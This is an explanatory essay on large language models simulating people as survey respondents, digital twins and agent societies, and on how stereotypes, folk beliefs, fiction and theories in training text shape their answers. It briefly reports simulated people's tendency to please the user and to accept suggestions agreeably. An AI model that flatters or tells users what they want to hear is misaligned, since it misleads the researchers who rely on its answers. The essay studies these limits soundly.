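# What simulated people inherit from the texts that language models learn from

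## What is a simulated person, and what can it inherit from text?

A simulated person is a large language model that answers questions or chooses actions in the role of a person described to it. Social scientists use simulated people in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, companies use them in place of customers, and political campaigns have begun to try them in place of voters. The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023 and has since become an industry. Its central difficulty is that language models learn about people from text that contains stereotypes, plots and theories as well as facts.

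### How a language model comes to play a person

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "home", which is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come" but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce a longer text, the program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the end, works out the probabilities again and repeats. Because each pick is partly random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations.

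The probabilities come from training. The program processes an enormous body of writing, the "training text", while a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to give the word that actually comes next a higher probability. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, has 175 billion of these numbers and learned from more than 45 terabytes of text. Training text consists of books, website articles and social media posts, and *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gives this variety as the reason simulating people looks feasible.

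A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model. For most of the models people use, developers have then trained the base model further, with worked examples, human ratings and other rewards, to turn it into an assistant. Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that the difference matters a great deal for simulation, because a base model holds a "mixture of voices" from hundreds of millions of authors and later training suppresses much of that breadth.

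Neither stage is designed to represent any population accurately. Statisticians have made synthetic data for decades, for instance to release population records without exposing anyone in them, but they build the generator to resemble a particular dataset and can check its output against that dataset. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) point out in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that these models have no such dataset to match.

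A persona prompt describes a particular person and makes the model play them. In one of Argyle and colleagues' prompts, the speaker introduces himself as conservative, "a strong Republican", white, male, upper-class and young. The prompt ends where he is about to list four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The answer is plausible, but it didn't come from an actual young Republican. According to Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, the model in such a case imitates what a person of that kind might say, based on traces in its training text, and does not draw from an actual demographic distribution.

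### Silicon samples, digital twins and agent societies

The simplest use is the silicon sample, a set of simulated people who stand in for survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and wrote one short backstory for each. They had a statistical reason for borrowing real participants. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model's overall estimate of a candidate's support would come out skewed. The overall estimate, however, splits into two factors, summed over all backstories:

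P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model has to supply only the first factor, how a given kind of person votes, because the survey supplies the second, how common each kind of person is. The result then depends on whether the model gets the first factor right. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model reproduces the links among ideas, attitudes and social background found in real subgroups.

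GPT-3 matched the survey totals quite well. Its estimate of support for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the survey, and its estimate for Donald Trump in 2016 was 43.2%, compared with 47.7%. For 2020, a year after its training text ended, its estimate for Trump was 47.2%, compared with 41.2% in the survey. Individual simulated votes matched the reported ones in 85 to 89% of cases.

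The backstories included the person's party and ideology, which makes that last figure less impressive. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess from the prompt, but fell to between 53 and 62% for pure independents, not far above chance. Argyle and colleagues fairly reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. In a separate study, whose simulated half cost $29, 2,873 people read four-word lists like the one above and guessed who had written them. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans.

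A digital twin is a simulated person built from one real individual. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on topics from their childhood to their views on current social issues. The transcripts averaged roughly 6,500 words. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. To question a twin, the researchers put the transcript, the survey answers or both into the prompt, left out the answer they wanted to predict, and told the model to imitate that person. In the revised version of the paper, twins given both sources matched 72.8% of the participants' answers to a standard social survey, compared with 79.5% for the participants themselves when they took it again two weeks later.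 A twin is still the general model with a much longer prompt, so when the interview has no bearing on a question, the answer has to come from what the model learned in training.

In agent societies, the most elaborate of the three, several simulated people interact over time. The best-known example is Smallville, a cartoon town of 25 characters that Park, Morris and colleagues built on the model then behind ChatGPT (*Generative Agents*, 2023). Each character starts from a one-paragraph description. A prompt could not hold everything that happens to a character, so the program keeps a written log for each one and retrieves only some entries before each decision. It scores every entry on recency, importance (which the model rates from 1 to 10) and relevance to the current situation, then passes the entries with the highest totals to the model. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also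 draws general conclusions from recent entries, and the program adds these to the log. The log also holds daily plans, which the program revises when something unexpected occurs.

The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news reached twelve other characters, and five of them turned up. (Verbs like "turned up" are shorthand, as the paper itself says. The program generates a sentence and moves a figure across a map.)

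To evaluate the system, 100 people ranked its characters' interview answers by how believable they were. The full system beat both versions with parts of the memory switched off and crowdworkers who wrote answers in character. Believability is a reasonable goal for a game but weak evidence about society. Nobody compared Smallville with a real town, and a scene that matches viewers' expectations of small-town life will score well whether or not small towns are like that.

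The paper also lists errors in which general knowledge from the training text overrode the facts of the town. One character described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. Some characters walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people. Other oddities probably came from later training. A wife addressed her husband with formal courtesy, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event.

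### Who uses them, and what they hope for

Joon Sung Park, the lead author of the papers on twins and towns, now runs Simile, a company that sells simulated respondents. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. Its clients include Deloitte, the financial app Wealthfront and the pharmacy chain CVS Health, which consulted 400,000 twins about why patients leave prescriptions unfilled. Simile's head of product says its responses are 85 to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Simile competes with Aaru, Artificial Societies, Helm and Rehearsals.

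Vendors are also targeting political campaigns. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups built from hundreds or thousands of invented voters. In universities, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different skill levels to judge Canada's national AI strategy, and *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents a shared tool for academic work with digital twins.

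Established pollsters are warier. Gallup is testing agents that Simile built from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's own panel, but in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter rule out using them for Gallup's published population estimates. They see more promise in testing questionnaires and modelling groups that are hard to interview. Pew Research Center does not produce synthetic opinion at all (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*). After Pew tested digital twins, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

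Simulation appeals to researchers partly because fewer people respond to surveys, which makes polling far more expensive (Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys*, 2026). In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue that human samples are costly and seldom representative, and that people who decline to take part may differ from those who accept. A simulation could serve as a pilot, exposing a design flaw or roughly estimating an effect's size before anyone pays for real participants. It could also repeat a study under dozens of small variations to check whether the conclusion holds. Eventually, it might let researchers study changes they cannot test on people, such as a sweeping change of government policy. Simulations have had some success in predicting the results of real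 experiments, as Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026.

Anthis and colleagues are more cautious than the sales material. For now, they recommend simulations only for pilots and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. They name five obstacles, all of which they consider tractable: answers that vary too little, systematic inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike output from mechanisms unlike human ones, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. Their argument seems sound for pilots, since later human data will correct the mistakes. It doesn't extend to the policy experiment, where there will never be a human result to check the simulation against. For such cases, they propose testing the components of the simulation separately on real people, which helps to the extent that results for the components predict the result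 for the whole.

### What people do and what people write

Language models learn mostly from what people have written about people, as in novels, newspaper columns and sociology textbooks, and less from records of what people did, such as supermarket receipts and turnout registers. Anthis and colleagues consider this one of the deeper obstacles to simulating people, because text from the internet reflects what people say there, which can differ from what they do elsewhere. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, similarly argues that voters are not the average of everything anyone has written about people like them.

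The two records overlap in places. A forum post is itself behaviour, so the training text is direct evidence of how people argue online. Plenty of writing also reports behaviour accurately, and such reports can be more accurate than people's accounts of themselves. Fortune (2026) relays an example from a co-founder of Aaru. In an Ernst & Young survey of 3,600 people, 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. The real figure, he said, is 20 to 30%, and Aaru's simulated respondents came out at roughly 40%. The company chose this example, and the training text may well have included articles about heirs who leave their parents' advisers. If it did, the text contained a fact that the respondents' own answers did not reflect.

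Four kinds of material seem most likely to pass from writing about people into a simulation. The first is group stereotypes. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in Pew's test exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. The second is folk sociology, or common beliefs, true or false, about how groups and societies work. A simulated crowd might stampede out of a burning theatre because many people believe that crowds panic. Story conventions may enter too, as perhaps happened in Smallville, where the researchers gave a character named Maria a secret crush on Klaus, and she invited him to the party and he gladly accepted. The last is academic theories. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' twins stayed closer to the textbook choice, which maximises earnings,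 than to what their originals chose.

These examples show what each kind would look like, but not where it comes from. Klaus may have accepted because characters in love stories tend to, or because later training makes characters agreeable.

What a simulated person inherits from text can still be accurate. Anthis and colleagues compare two occupations. About 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024, so a model that avoids the stereotype by simulating equal numbers of men and women is less accurate. Pharmacists were also once mostly men, but about 60% of those in the United States are now women, so the old stereotype is misleading. Theories inherited from text can also be accurate. Simulated traders who follow the textbook account of supply and demand will be right wherever real markets follow it, but their behaviour isn't independent evidence for that account.

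Patterns inherited from text can also apply to events that the text doesn't cover. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a study by Kozlowski and colleagues that used GPT-3 with training text ending in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The model reproduced the observed differences between Republicans and Democrats over pandemic policy in 84% of cases. It had no text about the pandemic, so those answers must have drawn on earlier writing about how the two parties differ.

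## Why would a model play people the way texts describe them?

A language model has only text to go on. When a researcher tells it to be a shopkeeper in a town that has had no electricity for a week, there is no town to check. The model can only estimate how a document that starts this way would continue. That estimate depends on the kind of document, since thrillers describe worse outcomes for shopkeepers than engineers' reports do.

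### The prompt as a clue to its source

A formula makes the idea precise:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(z | prompt) × p(answer | z, prompt)

Here z is a kind of source, such as novels or news reports, and the sum runs over every kind. The first factor, the weight, is the probability that a text which starts like the prompt is of kind z. The second is the probability that a text of kind z which starts this way goes on to give the answer. Argyle and colleagues used a formula of the same form for votes, but their weights came from a survey of real voters. The weights here come from the training text and the wording of the prompt.

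Suppose the prompt asks whether looting broke out during the blackout. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of source | Probability of looting in such texts | Weight for a plain prompt | Weight for a prompt that sounds like a field report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and films | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| News | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Textbooks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Field reports | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

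For the plain prompt, the model's probability of looting is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.535

and novels and films alone contribute 0.4 of it. (Films enter the training text as scripts, subtitles and plot summaries.) A researcher who rewrites the prompt in the dry style of a field report gets

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.205

The town is the same in both cases, and so is everything the model has learned about looting.

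Fiction can have a weight of one half even if it is a small share of the training text. By Bayes' rule, its weight is proportional to that share multiplied by how often fiction contains wording like the prompt's. If fiction made up 2% of the training text, its weight would reach one half once the prompt's wording was 49 times as common in fiction as in everything else. The wording of a scene with a named shopkeeper and a dark street might be that much more common in fiction, but the wording of a multiple-choice question from a household survey presumably would not be.

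The formula also implies that in a long simulation, earlier answers can change later ones. Suppose the model has answered that looting broke out, and the researcher then asks about a second, unrelated town in the same conversation. The first answer is now part of the prompt. Because looting is typical of fiction, the weight on novels and films rises from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ 0.535, or about 0.75, and the probability of looting in the second town rises from 0.535 to 0.69. Agent societies keep feeding earlier events back into the prompt, so one looted shop could lead to another. The characters would seem to be copying each other, when the only change would be that the text had come to resemble a disaster film.

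### Looting in real disasters

Disaster research suggests that most towns belong at the bottom of the table. In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, Quarantelli (1994) summarised research since the Second World War on highly urbanised, industrialised societies. He wrote that in a typical community disaster, often not a single case of looting seems to occur during the emergency. He added that any thefts are mostly committed by outsiders and usually involve items of little value, and that ordinary crime falls. A later review, *Social movements and collective behavior*, also describes looting in disasters as rare.

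Nevertheless, according to Quarantelli, typically 70 to 90% of people surveyed in a stricken area say they have heard stories of looting. The press reports looting, the security forces that arrive to prevent it, or its surprising absence, so the word appears in the coverage whether or not any looting happened.

Coverage of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, shows how far news reports can drift from what happened. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) examined two weeks of reports in three newspapers and found that journalists first wrote about the survivors as if they were rioters and then about the city as if it were a war zone. Much of this coverage relied on rumour and later proved inaccurate. In one widely circulated set of photographs, the captions described Black people as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them. The paper also cites research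 on disaster films, which repeat the same beliefs about how people behave in disasters. News and fiction are therefore not independent evidence in the blackout example, since both draw on these beliefs.

Blackouts are a difficult case for the sceptics. Van Brown (2019) points out in *Conflict or consensus?* that mass looting did occur in the New York City blackout of 1977, and that Quarantelli himself called it puzzling. Mass looting also occurred on the island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo and in New Orleans after Katrina. In van Brown's view, these places had long suffered from poverty and inequality, and the disaster set off existing anger. *Property Crime in Disaster* likewise reports that burglary increases after disasters in places that were already poor and are left unguarded.

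Crime records from across the United States show mixed effects from natural hazards. Delos Santos, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of (Violent) Crime*, found that crime fell after winter weather, rose after severe thunderstorms, and rose only briefly after hail and tornadoes. There is little research on looting. A systematic review, *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters* (2025), started from 2,467 records and kept eight articles.

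A good simulation would therefore give a low probability for most towns and a higher one for a few, depending on how poor the town was and how quickly help came. A model that returned 0.535 for every town would be badly wrong about the typical case and miss the differences researchers argue about.

### What people leave out

Looting stories belong to a wider pattern that researchers call reporting bias. People write about the unusual and omit what everyone already knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme drew attention to the problem in 2013, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Writers also seldom mention that grass is green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's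 maxim of quantity, the rule that speakers give listeners as much information as they need and no more.

Several tests use colours, because the colours of things are easy to check. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020) had models fill the gap in sentences such as "The ___ banana is tasty", and took the correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia. *The World of an Octopus* objects that Wikipedia has the same bias, and uses people's answers instead. On nearly every measure, colour counts from text matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several. Reporting bias predicts this result, because people don't need to mention an object's colour when it is the typical one.

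Larger models do better on the colour question. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They concluded that very large models can overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from which words appear next to each other.

It is less clear whether size also corrects the bias for social events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models correctly give impossible events a low probability, since such events hardly ever appear in text, but have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. The paper suggests this is because text contains too many of the unlikely ones. A big enough collection will include a sentence stating that bananas are yellow, but far fewer people write about a blackout in which the neighbours played cards and went to bed early.

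A test with real behaviour supports part of this explanation. We would expect texts to cover ordinary days badly, so a model that learned from them should simulate those days poorly without other data. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, compared simulated people's daily routines with observed ones. The correlation was 0.528 when the simulation had no real data to guide it and 0.912 when it did.

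Their heatwave result is harder to explain by reporting bias. Simulated people showed only 20.6% of the real change in behaviour when the model had no real data, and 46.4% when it did. If text simply taught models to exaggerate emergencies, the simulated change should have been too large. Perhaps people adapt to heat in undramatic ways, such as shifting errands to the evening, which few texts record either.

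### What the training text contains

The weights in the formula depend partly on how much of each kind of writing a model has learned from. Developers rarely list these amounts, so the best figures come from open collections. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They had a large model label a sample of pages by format, then trained a small program on those labels to label the rest.

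Personal blogs made up the largest share of the text, at 22.9%. News articles made up 9.0%, comment sections (including discussion forums) 8.3%, and creative writing only 1.9%. Question-and-answer forums, counted separately, made up 0.8%.

Developers then filter such collections for quality, which changes the proportions. Among the filters Wettig and colleagues studied, FineWeb-Edu keeps pages of educational value, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

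| Format | Share before filtering (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM-fasttext (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The educational selection contains half as much argument between strangers and several times as much explanation by experts. A model trained on it would probably rely more on academic theories when it plays a person, but Wettig and colleagues tested their models on knowledge and common sense, not on simulation.

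The 1.9% for creative writing understates fiction's role in training, because the crawl leaves out book collections. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. The first GPT was trained only on novels. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small open collection of 57 billion tokens, of which 37.8% is textbooks and literature, though nearly half of that portion is scientific papers.

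Story-like writing also extends well beyond fiction. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. They used 12 features, including conflict, sensory detail and how far the text presents events through one character's eyes. Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on conflict and on the character's viewpoint, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Blogs, user reviews and comment sections resembled creative writing in their use of a personal viewpoint. Someone who posts about a blackout is telling a story, and probably chose that evening because it was eventful. Johnson and colleagues oversampled narrative passages, so their figures don't measure what share of Dolma is narrative.

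Training data now also includes textbooks written by language models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one kind, made by prompting an existing model to write chapters about random keywords from web pages, with definitions, examples and exercises. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gathered source passages by topic, planned tables of contents and assembled 686,000 such books, totaling 32 billion tokens and covering more than 15,000 disciplines. These books create a difficulty for simulation because a textbook account of how crowds or markets behave can reach a model many times, in the words of an earlier model that learned it from text.

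These shares matter because different kinds of writing can affect a model differently. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), models trained on opinion pieces scored higher on standard tests than models trained on news. Roland and So ran a more revealing comparison with BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They trained two versions on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other with a quarter of the Wikipedia text replaced by novels.

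The version with novels was slightly worse at filling gaps in unseen Wikipedia articles, with 63% correct instead of 65%, but it was better at filling in about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could". When Roland and So had the models generate sentences, the Wikipedia version wrote about elections, chart positions and nesting birds. About half the sentences from the version with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. Novels therefore influenced roughly three-quarters of the output, although they made up only a quarter of the training text. The sample was small (fifty sentences) and the method of generation unusual, but the result illustrates how much a source's influence on the output can differ from its share of the training text.

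### Authors, characters and cameras

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict text better by representing the writer's beliefs and goals. The model never observes them, but people write for a purpose, so their beliefs and goals affect which words come next. Andreas reviews evidence that models do infer such properties from a passage and that the inferred properties influence how the models continue it.

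This is encouraging for simulation because it suggests how a few lines of description could produce a coherent point of view. But the person who writes a text may not be the person speaking in it. A first-person account by a frightened shopkeeper may come from a shopkeeper or from a novelist, who considers the reader when deciding what the shopkeeper does.

A related account describes the model as an actor. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that the idea of role play lets people use everyday words such as "believes" about a chatbot without attributing human beliefs to the program. This description fits persona prompts well, but it doesn't cover where the part comes from. For a simulated shopkeeper, the available scripts include memoirs, news interviews and zombie films.

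Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a good enough predictor has to model not only the author or the character but also, if only roughly, the world around the writer, because people's behaviour depends on their surroundings. They compare the collection of training text to a camera. The prompt contains what the camera has shown so far, and the model predicts what the camera will show next.

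On this account, if a researcher writes in a prompt that a town has lost power, the prompt establishes only that such a text exists. The model's continuation reflects whatever state of the world would best explain that text. If the best explanation is that someone is writing a thriller, the model will continue the thriller. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this danger under the heading of specifying reality rather than fiction. Their example is a prompt consisting of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could introduce a serious work on AI safety or an April Fools' joke.

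They also give an example of how a small change to a prompt can change the apparent source of a text. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. With "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is an AI safety organisation), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Each prompt was tried only once, and the model had further training after pretraining, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

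The problem should be worst for unprecedented events, which are also the ones researchers most want to simulate. Hubinger and colleagues asked another OpenAI model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it was inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it missed obvious clues that an article was fake, such as snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believe that the model treats text about the future as fiction. If it does, a model prompted about a policy that no country has tried may draw more on speculative novels than on policy evaluations.

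One proposed remedy is to give the model more evidence that the source is genuine, such as by adding independent reports of the same event to the prompt. Developers could also label every training document with its date and web address, so that a researcher could ask for text from a particular trustworthy site. Even then, the label the model observes can be wrong.

### How literally to take the mixture

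The formula is trivially true of any language model, because one can always split a probability into cases, though no one designed the models to sort documents into four kinds and average over them. The substantive claim is that models behave as if they infer a source and then write as that source would, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Madden describes the main theory in its favour, from Xie and colleagues (2022). They propose that a model infers a hidden concept from the examples in its prompt and answers accordingly. This would be Bayesian inference, the method of updating probabilities used to set the weights in the blackout example. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) instead propose that the network mimics such methods without carrying them out.

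Falck and colleagues (2024), whose work Madden also reports, tested a property that any consistent Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data is irrelevant:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

After n simulated people have answered, the prediction for the next person should equal the prediction for someone k places later, as long as nobody in between has answered. Another answer may change both predictions, as it did for the second town. Falck and colleagues found that the predictions of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted instead of staying equal, especially over long sequences. Models with extensive later training generally did worse than those with less.

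So the formula is a reasonable guide to which way a change of wording will shift an answer, but not to how far. Its weights also can't be determined from the answers alone. For example, a result of 0.535 could come from a heavy weight on fiction, or from a light weight on fiction combined with news reports that mention looting more often than the table assumes.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

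A more direct approach is to look for the passages behind a particular output. One method is to search for matching words, as the Allen Institute for AI's tool OLMoTrace does (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It compares an output with trillions of tokens of training text, so it requires a model whose training text is open to inspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for a short story in Chinese about a girl who loves reading. The model wrote about a little princess with a fox for a companion who likes to sit in a bamboo grove and gaze into the distance, and the tool found that span in the training text.

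The request had mentioned neither a princess nor a fox, so here we can trace a stock character to a source text. But matching outputs to source texts has limited use for silicon samples. If a simulated respondent answers "somewhat agree", those words occur in countless documents, and a match would not show which ones influenced the answer.

Influence functions address that question by estimating how an output would change if one training passage had counted slightly more during training. If ε is the extra weight on the passage and M is some measure of the output, such as its probability, the influence score is the rate at which M changes as ε increases from zero. Researchers approximate this score from the trained model because retraining it for every passage would be impractical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists studies that have applied the method to reasoning, factual recall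 and how models generalise, the last by Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023). It also warns that for neural networks the score does not directly predict the effect of retraining without the passage.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the method by retraining small models on controlled selections of text. They compared three ways of calculating influence, for grammar and for factual knowledge. On average, high-scoring passages were relevant to the output, but they did not always contain the property under study, and how often they did varied with the setting. If an answer about looting traced back to a disaster novel, that would therefore be a useful clue to the answer's origin but not proof, particularly in models far larger than the ones they retrained.

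None of these studies traced simulated people's answers to their source in the training data. A link to training text seems most natural for stories, but even there, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) calls inherited narrative bias a hypothesis and says the effect of narrative training text is largely uninvestigated. Johnson and colleagues suggest investigating it by training models on controlled mixtures of text.

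The weights may be easier to measure than the influence of single passages. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scheme, which they credit to McDonell and Reynolds, in which developers insert each document's date and web address at random points in its text. A model trained this way would learn to predict the date and address from the surrounding words. A researcher could then have the model predict the address after a persona prompt and compare the probabilities it gives to a newspaper's site and a fan-fiction site.

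## Do simulated members of a group resemble the group or its stereotype?

The digital twins that Smith and colleagues tested at Pew exaggerated group differences and made some answers nearly universal. These are different faults, though both might be called stereotyping. A simulation can exaggerate the gap between two groups while keeping the variety within each, or get the gap right while making everyone in a group answer alike.

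### Wrong averages, exaggerated gaps and missing variety

Suppose a survey asks people to rate their trust in the police from 0 to 100, and the population is split evenly between two groups. The numbers in this table are invented. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far answers typically are from their average.

| Sample | Average of group A | Average of group B | Gap | SD within each group | SD of whole sample |
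|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 60 | 20 | 25 | 26.9 |
| Wrong averages, right gap | 55 | 75 | 20 | 25 | 26.9 |
| Exaggerated gap | 30 | 70 | 40 | 25 | 32.0 |
| Too little variety | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Exaggerated gap and too little variety | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 22.4 |

For two equal groups, the last column follows from the two before it:

(SD of whole sample)² = (SD within groups)² + (gap ÷ 2)²

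The bottom row shows what most people mean by a stereotype, where everyone in the group is alike and unlike everyone outside it. A researcher who checks only the spread of the whole sample could miss this, because the simulated answers are only 17% less varied overall than the real ones. Variety within each group has fallen by 60%, but the gap between the groups has doubled, which offsets most of that loss in the overall spread.

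With yes-or-no questions, a wrong average and a loss of variety can be the same error. If a share p of a group answers yes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so it depends only on the average. If 70% of a group agrees with something but 95% of its simulated members do, the average is 25 points too high and the standard deviation drops from 0.46 to 0.22. The nearly universal answers in the Pew test are presumably errors of this kind. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, wrote in May 2026 that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much the public disagrees.

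### Polls of simulated groups

Several published estimates of the error come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In its first test, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), simulated samples missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and the congressional vote by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3% of real people did.

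Errors within demographic groups averaged about 8 points, though the firm's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later put this at 10. For Black respondents, the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points, and according to Futurism, the model overstated their disapproval. Black Americans do disapprove of Trump more than Americans in general, so here the model exaggerated a real difference.

For the smallest groups the error could reach 30 points, but some of that may come from the poll rather than the model. If a poll includes only 20 people from a group, its estimate for that group has a standard error of about 11 points from sampling alone.

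Verasight's later paper, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found the opposite problem. A twin system called THESEUS pulled each party's answers towards an even split, which made the parties look more alike than they are. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

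This explains how a simulated poll can look accurate overall but be far off within each party. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans hold a view, and a simulation returns 76% and 22%, it is wrong by 14 and 12 points. With equal numbers in each party, the overall figure moves only from 50% to 49%, because the errors nearly cancel. Adding more simulated people barely helps. When Verasight went from 500 to 5,000, the error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not systematic error.

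*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that models exaggerate some group differences and shrink others, depending on the topic. The study compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models often erased differences in people's reports of their own lives, such as their access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

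Ratto also compared the models with a simple rule that gives every group the survey's overall average, and the rule was more accurate. It had the advantage of using the real average, which someone who simulates a survey instead of running one doesn't have. It is also hard to beat where groups differ little. If a group's true figure is 4 points from the average, a model has to come within 4 points of the true figure to do better. The result doesn't prove that the models contain no information about groups. But anyone who has a published overall figure and wants to know about a subgroup would, on average, get a more accurate estimate by reusing that figure than by asking one of these models to play the subgroup.

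Two of Ratto's other findings seem more damaging. First, the models rarely identified correctly which groups differ most. If models doubled every gap, a researcher could correct this by halving the gaps, but no rescaling can repair a wrong ranking. Second, different models distorted the same group in different directions on the same question. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public writing, so if a stereotype in that writing were the whole cause, we would expect their errors to match more often.

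### Twins built from 500 answers

Simulated polls often give a model only a few facts about each respondent, which may be why it answers as a stereotype. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether much more information helps. They ran 19 studies, all with plans registered in advance, and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

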